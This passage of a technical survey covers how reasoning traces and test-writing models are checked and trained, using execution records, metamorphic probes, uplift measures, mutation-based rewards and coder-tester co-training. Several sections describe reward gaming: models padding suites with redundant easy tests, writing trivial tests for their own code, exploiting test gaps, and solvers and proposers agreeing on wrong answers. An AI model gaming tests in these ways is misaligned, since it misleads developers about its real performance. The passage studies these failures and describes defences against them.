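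For training, that may be what a developer wants. A model that has to write tests in one attempt will have no coverage report to react to, so it needs to learn to anticipate the missing case. But the traces would mislead someone trying to find out how DeepSeek-R1 reasons, because the merging prompt tells the model to hide the failures and corrections that shaped the result.

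## Testing the reasoning itself

Repo-Smith's loop ran the test files but could not run the traces attached to them. A run can also test a trace if the trace contains a claim the run could contradict.

Traces about code are full of such claims. In an earlier example, a model testing `fee` wrote that `<` is true when both sides are equal but still produced a correct test. Its false statement implies that the condition `age < 18` is true at age 18. A developer can check this by running `fee(18)` with a tool that keeps an execution record, which is a log of the lines run and the variable values:

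```
call     fee           age = 18
line     if age < 18   False
line     return 10
return   10
```

The second line contradicts the trace.

Researchers have tested reasoning traces in three ways. They have compared a trace with an execution record, turned it into a small program and run that program on a changed question, or given it to another model and counted how many more problems that model solves.

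### Explaining bugs from a record

An execution record doesn't help a model much if the model misreads it. *NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) gave language models faulty Python programs with the record written into the code as comments, listing the variables that changed on each line. It asked the models to explain each bug and then fix it. Only about 30% of the explanations by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, were right, and some mentioned errors that the record did not contain. On one of two benchmarks, asking for explanations lowered the average fix rate of six models from 56.2% to 48.4%.

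In the NExT method, the model reads the program's execution record for each difficult repair task and writes 32 explanations, each followed by a corrected program. The developers keep the attempts whose program passes all the tests, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. PaLM 2-L's fix rate on new problems rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. Human raters also judged its bug explanations for 104 tasks. After training, the number they rated completely correct rose from 27 to 48, and the number they rated wrong fell from 53 to 32.

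Almost a third of the explanations were still wrong. NExT shows the record to the model but never compares the explanation with it. It selects attempts only by whether the program passes the tests, so it can keep an attempt whose explanation is wrong. The explanations also did little to raise the fix rate on the first attempt, where a version trained to write corrected programs without explaining them did about as well. They did help when the model had ten attempts.

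### Comparing an explanation with the record

Thakur and colleagues make the comparison that NExT leaves out. They start from programs and tests chosen by the agreement score described earlier, and then build each training example as follows:

1. Run the program on one test and log every executed line, every change to a variable and the return value.
2. Give a model the code, the record, the input and the output, and ask it to explain how the input leads to the output.
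3. For each sentence of the explanation, have a model pick out the variables, values and branches it mentions. A program then looks for them in the next 15 steps of the record and among the values that the variables already hold.
4. Discard the explanation if it mentions something the program cannot find, or if its final answer differs from the real one.

The pipeline discarded about 30% of the explanations. One of them described a binary search for the number 5 in the list [1, 3, 5, 7]. Its description of the first round was correct. In its description of the second round, the search reached the 5, which was neither larger nor smaller than the target, but then continued to the left and failed. According to the record, the program tested for equality, found a match and returned position 2. The check rejected the explanation because it included a branch that never ran and gave one variable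 a value that the variable never held.

The check looks for values and branches but does not test the reasons that connect them. If an explanation of `fee(18)` says the condition is false because 18 is larger than 10, the sentence would probably pass, since both numbers are in the record and the condition is false. A sentence with no value or branch to look up, such as a remark that the approach was thorough, cannot fail.

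A more serious gap appears in the explanations that run backwards from output to input. Thakur and colleagues print one for a function that splits a list into parts, sorts each part in a separate thread and returns the whole list in order. The explanation starts from the output [−2, −1, 0, 3] and concludes that the input was [−2, 3, −1, 0] with two threads. Every value it mentions is correct, but the argument is invalid because all 24 orderings of the four numbers give the same output. The model had taken the order from the record, which its instructions told it to match.

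To measure the effect on training, Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several versions of the data. LiveCodeBench-Exec and CRUXEval ask a model to predict what a program returns, while HumanEval asks it to write programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Training data | LiveCodeBench-Exec | CRUXEval, outputs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
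| Questions and answers without explanations | 52.7 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
| Explanations written without a record, chosen by a model judge | 59.3 | 54.1 | 75.5 |
| Explanations of recorded runs, with one solution and one test per problem | 62.1 | 55.8 | 77.0 |
| Full pipeline | 68.2 | 59.7 | 81.5 |

On LiveCodeBench-Exec, replacing judged explanations with explanations of recorded runs added 2.8 points, and choosing the code and tests by agreement added another 6.1. Most of the advantage over the model judge therefore came from having better programs to explain, which seems to contradict their conclusion that grounding the explanations in real runs matters most. They did not test explanations of recorded runs without the matching step, so the experiment does not show what effect discarding 30% of the explanations had.

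IBM's Granite-3.3-8B reached 44.9% on LiveCodeBench-Exec after training on 25,000 examples but only 34.1% after training on all 54,000. The smaller set contained only problems that the model had failed before training, so the result is evidence for choosing harder problems. Thakur and colleagues take it as evidence that verifiability matters far more than volume, but all 54,000 examples had passed the same check. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two sets gave almost the same score, 67.0% and 66.5%.

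They also examined whether the trained model's own traces had improved. If the reasoning drives the answer, consistent traces should lead to right answers more often than inconsistent ones. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with a more consistent trace than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. It rose from 0.502 before training to 0.567 after, so although the trained model predicted outputs considerably better, the consistency of a trace still revealed very little about whether its answer was right. The trained model's traces also contained a much greater variety of variable names and values, which made them more specific but not necessarily more accurate.

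Other evidence on execution records is less encouraging. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) compared existing ways of giving code models information from execution records and found that they improved neither fine-tuning nor the results of spending more computation on each answer. Thakur and colleagues may have done better because of how they selected their problems and programs, or because two of their benchmarks test the skill that an explained run demonstrates.

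### Asking about the steps directly

Explanations in prose are awkward to check because somebody has to decide which claims they contain. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, avoid this by turning the record into questions with a single right answer. For `fee(18)`, the questions might be which line runs after the `if` and what value `age` has at that point. During reinforcement learning, the model predicts the program's output and answers up to ten such questions. Its reward is:

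$$R = 2\big((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\big)$$

*R*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, *R*<sub>steps</sub> is the share of questions answered correctly, and α is a weight. With α at 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues used, the reward is the sum of the two scores. A model that predicts the right output gets a reward of 1.2 if it answers two of ten questions correctly and 1.9 if it answers nine correctly. An outcome reward would be the same in both cases.

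Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on short synthetic Python programs that it had predicted correctly in at most three of ten attempts. They then tested it on REval, which asks about the course of a run as well as its result, and on two other benchmarks. The last column averages all seven scores from the three benchmarks:

| Training | Which line runs next | Variable values | Final output | Average |
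|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 51.7 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Rewards for final answers only | 50.4 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for final answers only | 51.4 | 67.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for steps and final answers | 73.0 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 |

With worked examples and outcome rewards, the model's accuracy at predicting a program's final output rose by 22 points, but its accuracy at predicting which line would run next rose by less than 2. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which outcome rewards increased correct paths but not valid traces.

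Adding rewards for the steps raised next-line accuracy to 73.0% but improved output accuracy by only 0.9 points. Part of the improvement must come from practice, because the training questions closely resemble those in REval. When Tang and colleagues scored only the questions about variable values, next-line accuracy was 54.6%, so training on each kind of question mostly improved the skill it tested. The step rewards also modestly improved program writing. After a further round of training with unit tests, the model averaged 57.1% on nine coding scores, compared with 54.9% for the version without step rewards.

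Some of IBM's gain on HumanEval may come from teaching a base model to follow instructions. The base model that Thakur and colleagues trained on IBM's data solved 81.5% of HumanEval, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, solved 88.4% in Tang and colleagues' tests.

ExecVerify grades answers to questions about a program's run, so a model could answer them all correctly and still write a confused trace. The method also needs a program to ask about. The training programs average ten lines and use few libraries, and Tang and colleagues did not try the method on whole projects. *CoRE* (2026) uses similar questions to evaluate models instead of training them. For each problem, language models write roughly four questions about values in the middle of a run. The answers come from execution records, and human experts review the questions.

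*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to problems stated in everyday language. It rewrites programming-contest problems as stories and adds logging points to the accepted solutions. Each logged value is a checkpoint for the model's reasoning, and the reward is the share of checkpoints the model reaches. Qwen3-8B's average score on general reasoning benchmarks was 60.2 before training, 63.8 after training with an outcome reward and 65.2 with the checkpoint reward. Training with rewards from two models trained to judge mathematical steps gave 61.4 and 62.1. On general reasoning, logged values worked better than judges used outside their field, but only slightly better than checking the answer alone. On coding benchmarks, the checkpoint reward did slightly worse than the outcome reward.

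### Running the reasoning on a changed question

All of these methods need an existing program whose run can be recorded. Hegde instead makes a program out of the trace, in work on the GSM8K school problems. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. LLaMA-2-7B-chat reasoned as follows:

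$$16 \times 3 = 48 \qquad 48 - 3 = 45 \qquad 45 - 4 = 41 \qquad 2 \times 41 = 82$$

The right answer is $18. All four equations are true, but multiplying the eggs by the number eaten makes no sense. A checker that looks for false arithmetic finds no error here, and it found none in 67.1% of the model's wrong traces. The detector that Hegde used to choose answers for a retry also looked for unused quantities, unexplained numbers and other signs of error. It flagged 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly and 18.3% of the traces with right answers, so it was worse than chance at picking out these wrong plans.

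Hegde's probe replaces each number in the trace with the quantity it came from, either in the question or in an earlier step. The result is a program:

```python
def earnings(eggs, eaten, baked, price):
    a = eggs * eaten
    b = a - eaten
    c = b - baked
    return price * c
```

The probe then changes one number in the question and runs the program with the new number. It also puts the changed question to the model, which has to solve it afresh. If the two answers agree, the probe supports the trace. Otherwise it refutes the trace. Hegde tried two changes on the egg problem:

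| Change | Program's answer | Model's new answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

The program and the model disagree both times, so the probe refutes the trace. No step uses the true answer. The method borrows from metamorphic testing, in which software testers who do not know the right output check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent.

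Not every number is suitable. The trace must use it, since changing an irrelevant number would leave every answer the same. The number must appear only once in the question, the new value must not match another number there, and the changed question must still make sense, without half an egg or a negative price. The change must also alter the program's answer. Of the 1,319 test questions, 937 had a suitable number, and for 847 of those the model's first trace had a readable answer. The results for these 847 were:

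| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

A supported trace was almost twice as likely as an average one to have the right answer. The probe refuted 81% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, which the detector had mostly missed. But it also refuted 45.5% of the traces with right answers.

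These false refutations arose mainly because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so a sound program often disagreed with a wrong new answer. Accidental agreement is less likely, so Hegde recommends counting support in a trace's favour but never counting refutation against it. Even used this way, the probe did not significantly improve accuracy, because retries repaired few answers. The best policy used the probe to choose between a first attempt and a retry, and solved 382 questions instead of 367.

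The probe would separate traces much better if the right answer to the changed question were known. Hegde checked this on 1,500 training traces. Programs from traces with right answers gave the right new answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for programs from traces with wrong answers. A developer who writes problems from a template, or who has a correct program for each one, can compute the new answer without relying on the model.

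Without a known answer, the probe tests whether the model consistently follows the procedure in its trace, so it can support a wrong procedure. If LLaMA had multiplied the eggs by the number eaten every time, the probe would have supported the trace. The probe wrongly supported traces most often when the plan was wrong (40 of 180 traces). A better model should cause fewer false refutations, because it would answer more of the changed questions correctly. But if its remaining mistakes are more systematic, the probe will miss more of them.

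All the percentages also concern whether the answer was right, because nobody judged whether the reasoning was sound. The probe's ability to find lucky traces, which have a right answer but bad reasoning, is therefore unmeasured. The program extractor would also need work before it could handle traces from current reasoning models. It cannot tell an equation the model asserts from one it tries out or takes back, and long traces contain many of both.

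Hegde's experiments cover only arithmetic, but a similar probe could work for unit tests. If a model writes in its trace that the price changes at 18 and that a test should therefore call `fee(18)`, the developer could change the limit in the code to 21 and ask for tests again. A model that follows its stated plan should now call `fee(21)`.

### Giving the trace to another model

A developer may care more about whether a reasoning trace helps produce a correct program than about whether each step is true. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure how much a trace helps with TraceLift, a system that divides the work between two models. A planner writes only the reasoning. An executor reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the program, which is then run against the tests. Because the executor's parameters stay fixed, any improvement must come from the planner's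 traces.

For a problem *P* and a trace *R*, the uplift is the executor's pass rate with the trace minus its pass rate without one:

$$u(P,R) = \hat p(P,R) - \hat p_0(P) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(E_k(P,R)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(E_k(P,\varnothing)\big)$$

*E*<sub>k</sub> is the executor's *k*th attempt, *V* is 1 if that attempt passes and 0 if not, and ∅ is an empty trace. Han and colleagues normally set *K* to 3. If the executor passes all three attempts with the trace and one of three without it, the uplift is 2/3. A misleading trace has a negative uplift.

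The reward for the planner combines the uplift with the test result and a quality score *q* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

A passing trace with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.8 if its uplift is 2/3, but only 0.5 if it has no uplift. On a problem that the executor always solves without help, the uplift cannot be positive, so a high quality score adds nothing. A harmful trace receives a larger penalty if it is well written.

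The executor's pass rate without a trace affects training only because the formula multiplies the uplift by the quality score. Han and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average reward. This baseline pass rate is the same for all those attempts, so it would cancel out if the reward simply added the uplift to the test result. The uplift would then amount to an ordinary pass rate measured over more runs.

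That score comes from a reward model trained on 6,000 groups of traces. Each group contains a good trace for one problem and several copies that are in effect mutants of the reasoning, each with a planted error such as a missing edge case or a loop that runs once too often. A language model that could see the final program or answer graded every trace on five criteria. The reward model learned to reproduce those grades and to rank the good trace above the damaged ones. The quality score therefore depends on a model judge's grades, with the weaknesses that earlier sections described. The planted errors give some protection against those weaknesses, because the reward model is trained to rank a damaged trace below the original however fluent it is.

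Han and colleagues trained three small models as planners and compared TraceLift with training on test results alone. The scores are average percentages over four coding benchmarks:

| Planner | Untrained | Test results only | TraceLift | Gain over test results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 | 2.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 | 2.44 |

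Towards the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B's traces averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with test results only, so the improvement did not come from longer traces. On mathematics, the gains ranged from 0.84 to 4.51 points. They were similar when the planner had to solve the problems itself, so the traces were not just messages that only one executor could use.

All three models improved on all four coding benchmarks, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 2.61 points is about 30 problems out of 1,200. Han and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs, but every HumanEval score corresponds to a whole number of its 164 problems, which would be a strange coincidence for averages of three separately trained models. The runs were more likely repeated evaluations of the same model, which would not show how much the results vary between training runs. Scores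 at different values of *K*, the number of comparisons, give some idea of that variation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.75 with one comparison, 54.89 with three and 53.18 with five. More comparisons should make the uplift more accurate, yet with five the gain over test results shrank to 0.9 points. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more runs dilutes the signal, but chance could also explain the drop.

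They also removed parts of the reward for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Average on code |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 52.28 |
| Test results and quality score, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Quality score times uplift, without test results | 52.69 |
| Full reward | 54.89 |

Adding the quality score without the uplift did slightly worse than using test results alone, so rewarding traces that look good to a judge brought no benefit by itself. No version combines test results with uplift and leaves out the quality score, so the experiment doesn't show whether uplift would help without it.

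A trace can earn uplift without containing any reasoning, which is one reason to keep some measure of quality. For example, a planner can write out the finished program and leave the executor nothing to work out. One of the judge's five criteria for code penalises this. The criteria for mathematics have no equivalent, so a trace can earn uplift by stating the answer without penalty.

Ni and colleagues had already used a simpler version of this measurement. They gave explanations of bugs to two smaller models and counted how often those models then fixed the program. The smaller models succeeded on 22.5% of first attempts with explanations from the untrained PaLM 2-L and on 28.8% with explanations from the trained version. Human raters also preferred the trained model's explanations and rated them about as highly as GPT-3.5's, which helped the smaller models about as much. Average usefulness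 therefore agreed with human judgement across these three sets of explanations, but this does not show that the measure can identify an individual bad explanation.

The Repo-Smith experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote tests from the final merged traces was also a measurement of this kind, but its baseline was the model's own first reasoning instead of no reasoning. The pass rate fell by 6 points. A pipeline that measured uplift in each round could have detected the problem while still repairing the files.

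### One trace under each check

The same trace can fail one check and pass others. For example, the trace that wrongly describes `<` as true for equal values still ends by recommending a test that `fee(18)` is 10. Comparing the trace with the execution record exposes the false statement. A second model given the trace will probably follow the recommendation and write a good test, so the uplift may well be high. If the limit in the code moves to 21 and the first model now tests `fee(21)`, the probe also supports the trace, because the model is following its plan despite the false statement.

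Another trace might correctly describe how `fee(30)` skips the first branch and returns 10, then propose only that test. Every step matches the record, but the test kills neither the `age <= 18` nor the `age < 19` mutant, so a developer who measures uplift in mutants killed would see little benefit.

This second trace has a weakness typical of explained runs. It records that `fee(18)` returned 10 but gives no reason for choosing 18. A model has to make such choices before anything has run, whether it is writing tests or writing a program from a description. Training on explained runs can teach a model what code does, which helps it predict outputs and find bugs, but it provides few examples of deciding what to write.

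Uplift covers the choice of test, because a trace that identifies the right case helps the executor. But like the measures of causal importance and sufficiency, it can miss a false step that the executor overlooks or corrects. Uplift also depends on the executor. A strong one may succeed without the trace, leaving no uplift to measure, and a weak one may fail to use a sound trace.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Comparing a trace with a record takes one run of the program and a model call to extract the claims. Hegde's probe needs one new answer from the model, and 988 probes took about 4.3 hours on a single older graphics card. Measuring uplift with *K* = 3 takes three executor attempts per trace and three more per problem, plus the test runs. A developer with many traces could compare them with records first and measure uplift only for those that match, though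 none of these studies tried that combination.

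## Turning check results into training data and rewards

A developer can use the score from an executable check to select fine-tuning examples or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

By 2022, researchers were using check results both to select training data and to set rewards. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the traces that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. CodeRL, from the same year, took its reward from unit tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe it as an early system in which one network wrote programs and a second, called a critic, helped turn the share of tests passed into more detailed feedback.

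Selection takes less compute and is easier to inspect. The developer runs the checks once, and can read a sample of the results and remove examples affected by a faulty test before training starts. The examples can also come from a stronger model, whose methods the trained model might never have found on its own. But the trained model learns nothing from the discarded failures, and the examples stay the same as it improves.

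In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current attempts, including the failed ones, which takes a lot of compute. Each training run in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) took about 64 hours of high-end GPU time, although the problems were short and had only three tests each. The model can also be rewarded thousands of times for exploiting the same gap in the tests, which can make such exploits more common. And under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. Many developers therefore fine-tune the model first, so that it solves some of the harder problems, and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

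### Whether to drop the examples that fail

It seems obvious that a developer should fine-tune only on examples that pass. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, found that this can make the model worse. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 736,712 Python solutions, with reasoning traces, to 28,904 competitive programming questions. For about 445,000 of the solutions they had tests, and 34% of these passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all of them, on the passing ones, and on an equal number of failing ones. The last two columns give the percentage of problems each model solved:

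| Training examples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passing only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failing only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The full set has the advantage of size, but the other two sets are the same size as each other, and training on the failing solutions still produced a better model than training on the passing ones. Ahmad and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the failing solutions belonged to harder questions.

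Filtering out failed attempts reduces the share of hard problems in the training data, because a model fails those more often. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems and succeeds 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. The filter keeps about 900 traces from easy problems and 100 from hard ones, so the share from hard problems falls from 50% to 10%. About 35 of the hard problems disappear from the data because none of their ten attempts passed.

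A failed trace for a hard problem can still be worth imitating. It may break the problem down sensibly and use a suitable algorithm, even though the resulting code misses one edge case or runs too slowly. A passing trace for an easy problem may contain nothing the model could not already do.

However, the two equal-sized sets covered different problems, so the experiment does not show that errors are harmless. A fairer test would compare passing and failing traces for the same problems. The failing set's advantage was only 0.2 points on CodeContests, compared with 5.3 on LiveCodeBench. Neither benchmark checks the trained model's reasoning.

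Other results also suggest that the choice of problems matters. Filtering Repo-Smith's examples did not significantly change the trained model's pass rate, and one of IBM's models did better when trained on a smaller set of problems it had previously failed. Ahmad and colleagues got their largest gains from adding more unique, varied and difficult questions.

A sensible compromise would be to filter traces within each problem instead of across the whole collection. The developer would keep passing traces where they exist, make extra attempts at problems that have none, and limit the number of traces per easy problem. If a hard problem still has no passing trace, a developer who wants the highest benchmark score might keep a failed one, but a developer who wants sound reasoning should leave it out.

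### Rewarding tests for new kills

When a model's output is a test suite, the obvious reward is the mutation score. But if each test earns a reward for every mutant it kills, the model can collect the same reward repeatedly by writing the same easy test with different numbers. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of repetition in CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests for a problem, the first five typically accounted for more than 85% of the mutation score.

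MIST-RL therefore rewards a test only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has killed. The reward for test number *t* is:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the test fails on the original code} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ \alpha Q_t + \beta \Delta_t & \text{if it passes and kills new mutants} \end{cases}$$

Δ<sub>t</sub> is the total weight of the newly killed mutants, and *R*<sub>fail</sub> is a negative number. *Q*<sub>t</sub> is a small bonus for precise assertions. The penalty for a redundant test grows with its position in the suite:

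$$\rho_t = 0.5\,e^{t/10}$$

The reward for the whole suite is the sum of the rewards for its tests divided by the square root of their number.

The first condition rules out the false kills that probably inflated the mutation scores in the Repo-Smith experiments.

The `fee` function from earlier sections shows how the rule works. Take the four mutants that a test can kill: `age <= 18`, `age < 19`, `age > 18`, and the one whose last line returns 11. Let every mutant weigh 1, set β to 3 and ignore the small bonus. Suppose the model writes these three tests:

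| Test | Mutants killed | New kills | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(30)` is 10 | `age > 18`, returns 11 | 2 | 6 |
| `fee(40)` is 10 | `age > 18`, returns 11 | 0 | −0.61 |
| `fee(18)` is 10 | `age <= 18`, `age < 19`, returns 11 | 2 | 6 |

The suite's reward is 11.39/√3, or about 6.6. Without the second test it would be 12/√2, or about 8.5, so the model learns to leave that test out.

The published settings are inconsistent in places. One appendix sets β to 3 and the penalty for a failed test to −1, while another sets them to 1 and −10. According to the main text, mutants in more complex lines weigh more, but the printed algorithm gives all the mutants of a function the same weight. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code.

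Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B and compared the trained model with it and with Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model:

| | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, mutants killed | 45.53% | 58.69% | 74.03% |
| HumanEval+, average suite length | 7.61 | 5.12 | 6.14 |
| HumanEval+, tests that pass on correct code | 70.61% | 74.31% | 74.86% |
| MBPP+, mutants killed | 61.08% | 66.50% | 70.27% |
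| MBPP+, average suite length | 6.55 | 4.35 | 5.17 |
| MBPP+, tests that pass on correct code | 72.67% | 80.24% | 77.54% |

MIST-RL's suites were shorter than CodeRM-8B's and killed more mutants, by 28.5 points on HumanEval+ and 9.2 points on MBPP+. Qwen3-14B wrote even shorter suites, and on MBPP+ a larger share of its tests passed on correct code.

Both parts of the reward helped. When Zhu and colleagues ignored which mutants earlier tests had killed, the mutation score on HumanEval+ fell to 65.1%. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew from 6.14 to 14.20 tests.

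The MIST-RL paper gives the example of a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant of this function skips the first rotation. CodeRM-8B's test used the list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which needs a later rotation, so the mutant still gave the right answer. MIST-RL's test used [2, 1], which only the first rotation can sort, and killed the mutant.

The improvement in mutation score carried over only partly to a practical task, choosing the best of several candidate programs. The test-writing model wrote suites for the candidates, and each candidate got one vote for every suite it passed. With ten candidates per problem on HumanEval+, MIST-RL's suites selected a correct program for 48.78% of problems, compared with 45.73% for CodeRM-8B's, a lead of 3.05 points, or five problems out of 164. With 20 candidates, the lead shrank to 1.2 points, or two problems. The voting may hide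 some of the improvement, because the model wrote each suite with a candidate program as input and could copy that program's mistakes into the expected results.

### Training testers and coders together

MIST-RL's mutants come from fixed rules. The wrong programs that a model writes while it learns to code are another source of faults, and they change as the model improves. *ATGen* (2025) uses them to train a test writer. A code generator searches for programs that pass the test writer's current tests but fail a trusted reference suite. The test writer is then rewarded for tests that have the right expected result and expose the fault.

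Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train a single model in both roles, with a method called CURE. For each problem, the model writes several programs and several tests, and a program runs every combination. CURE counts a program as right if it passes all of the problem's reference tests. A generated test then gets one of two rewards:

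- If every right program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any right program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the model writes eight versions of `fee`, and three of them use `<=` by mistake while the other five are right. A test that `fee(18)` is 10 scores +3. A test that `fee(18)` is 0 scores −3, because it rejects the right programs and accepts the wrong ones. A test that `fee(30)` is 10 passes on all eight versions and scores 0. A test with a misspelt import fails on all eight and also scores 0, so the rule doesn't distinguish a useless test from a broken one.

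The rule comes from an analysis of when generated tests can identify the better program. Let *p* be the probability that a generated test is right, *a* the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. As the number of tests grows, a right program almost certainly passes more of them than a wrong one if and only if:

$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b > 0$$

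Suppose 60% of the tests are right, and wrong programs pass 40% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Then μ is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, and more tests will help. But if the model misreads problems the same way when it writes programs and tests, so that wrong programs pass 90% of the wrong tests, μ is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and no number of extra tests will identify the right program.

CURE can penalise such shared mistakes only because it has reference tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasise that it needs no reference programs, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that it still uses a reference. After training on about 4,500 problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models wrote correct programs 5.3% more often on the first attempt and improved by 9.0% at choosing among 16 programs with their own tests.

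Using one model in both roles creates another problem if it can see its own program while writing the tests. It can write trivial tests that the program will pass, and the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Code-A1 therefore trains two models with opposing rewards. The coder earns more by passing tests, and the tester earns more when the coder fails, so the tester can safely read the coder's program and target its particular weaknesses.

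Opposing rewards could also encourage the tester to write wrong tests that no right program can pass. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test on a reference solution. If the expected result is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's result, but the test counts as invalid when the tester's reward is calculated. The rewards are:

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \frac{P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}}{2} \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \frac{V}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

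*P*<sub>new</sub> is the share of new tests that the program passes, and *V* is the share of the tester's tests that are valid. *P*<sub>old</sub> is the share the program passes of the stored tests that earlier programs failed, which keeps the coder from reintroducing old bugs. If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and all the new tests are valid, the coder earns 0.6 and the tester 0.85.

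The table shows the average percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes solved on three coding benchmarks. In the self-play version, one model played both roles but could not see the program when it wrote tests.

| Model size | Untrained | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
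| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every size, but its lead over human-written tests was only 0.35 points for the largest model. When Wang, Yan and colleagues hid the program from the tester, the smallest model's score fell to 55.00. They also trained a new coder on a fixed set of tests written by the trained tester, and it scored 56.75, almost as high as when both models were trained together. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better tests, and much less from adapting them during training.

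The reference solution matters more than keeping the two models separate. Both models start from the same checkpoint, so they are likely to misread the same descriptions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same risk for separate software agents built on one model. Even after training, fewer than 40% of the tests written by the 7-billion-parameter tester were correct on a separate benchmark. Without a reference solution to correct them, most tests of that quality would penalise correct programs.

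When no reference exists, a developer can at least keep the evaluator's training data separate from the examples it evaluates. *False Frontiers* (2026) tests this on search agents, where a proposer writes questions with answers and a solver learns to answer them. The two can come to agree on wrong answers, which looks like progress. To prevent this, *False Frontiers* split the source material in half and scored the questions from each half with a solver trained only on the other. This reduced false agreement in the last round from 6.1% to 3.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.8% to 3.7% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The remaining cases may include mistakes that all the solvers inherited from their original training.

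### Predicting results without running the tests

Rewards based on mutants require many test runs. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the results instead. The model takes a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and predicts whether the new test will run and pass, whether it will increase coverage, and whether it will kill more mutants. The researchers got the training labels by running the tests in their data set of 22,285 Java, Python and Go examples.

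A 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in less than three hours, whereas building the projects and running the tests took several days. But the predictions were only moderately accurate, and even the best version, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69 out of 1. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The 7-billion-parameter version did worst on mutants, at 0.63, although mutation testing is where avoiding runs would save the most time.

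Bruches and colleagues also compared the share of new tests that were really useful, meaning that they worked and improved either coverage or the mutation score, with the share the model predicted. The table gives both for tests written by three models:

| Author of the tests | All, actual | All, predicted | Go, actual | Go, predicted | Java, actual | Java, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
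| GPT-5 | 36% | 33% | 67% | 41% | 7% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 9% | 17% | 19% | 25% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 27% | 17% | 41% | 1% | 14% |

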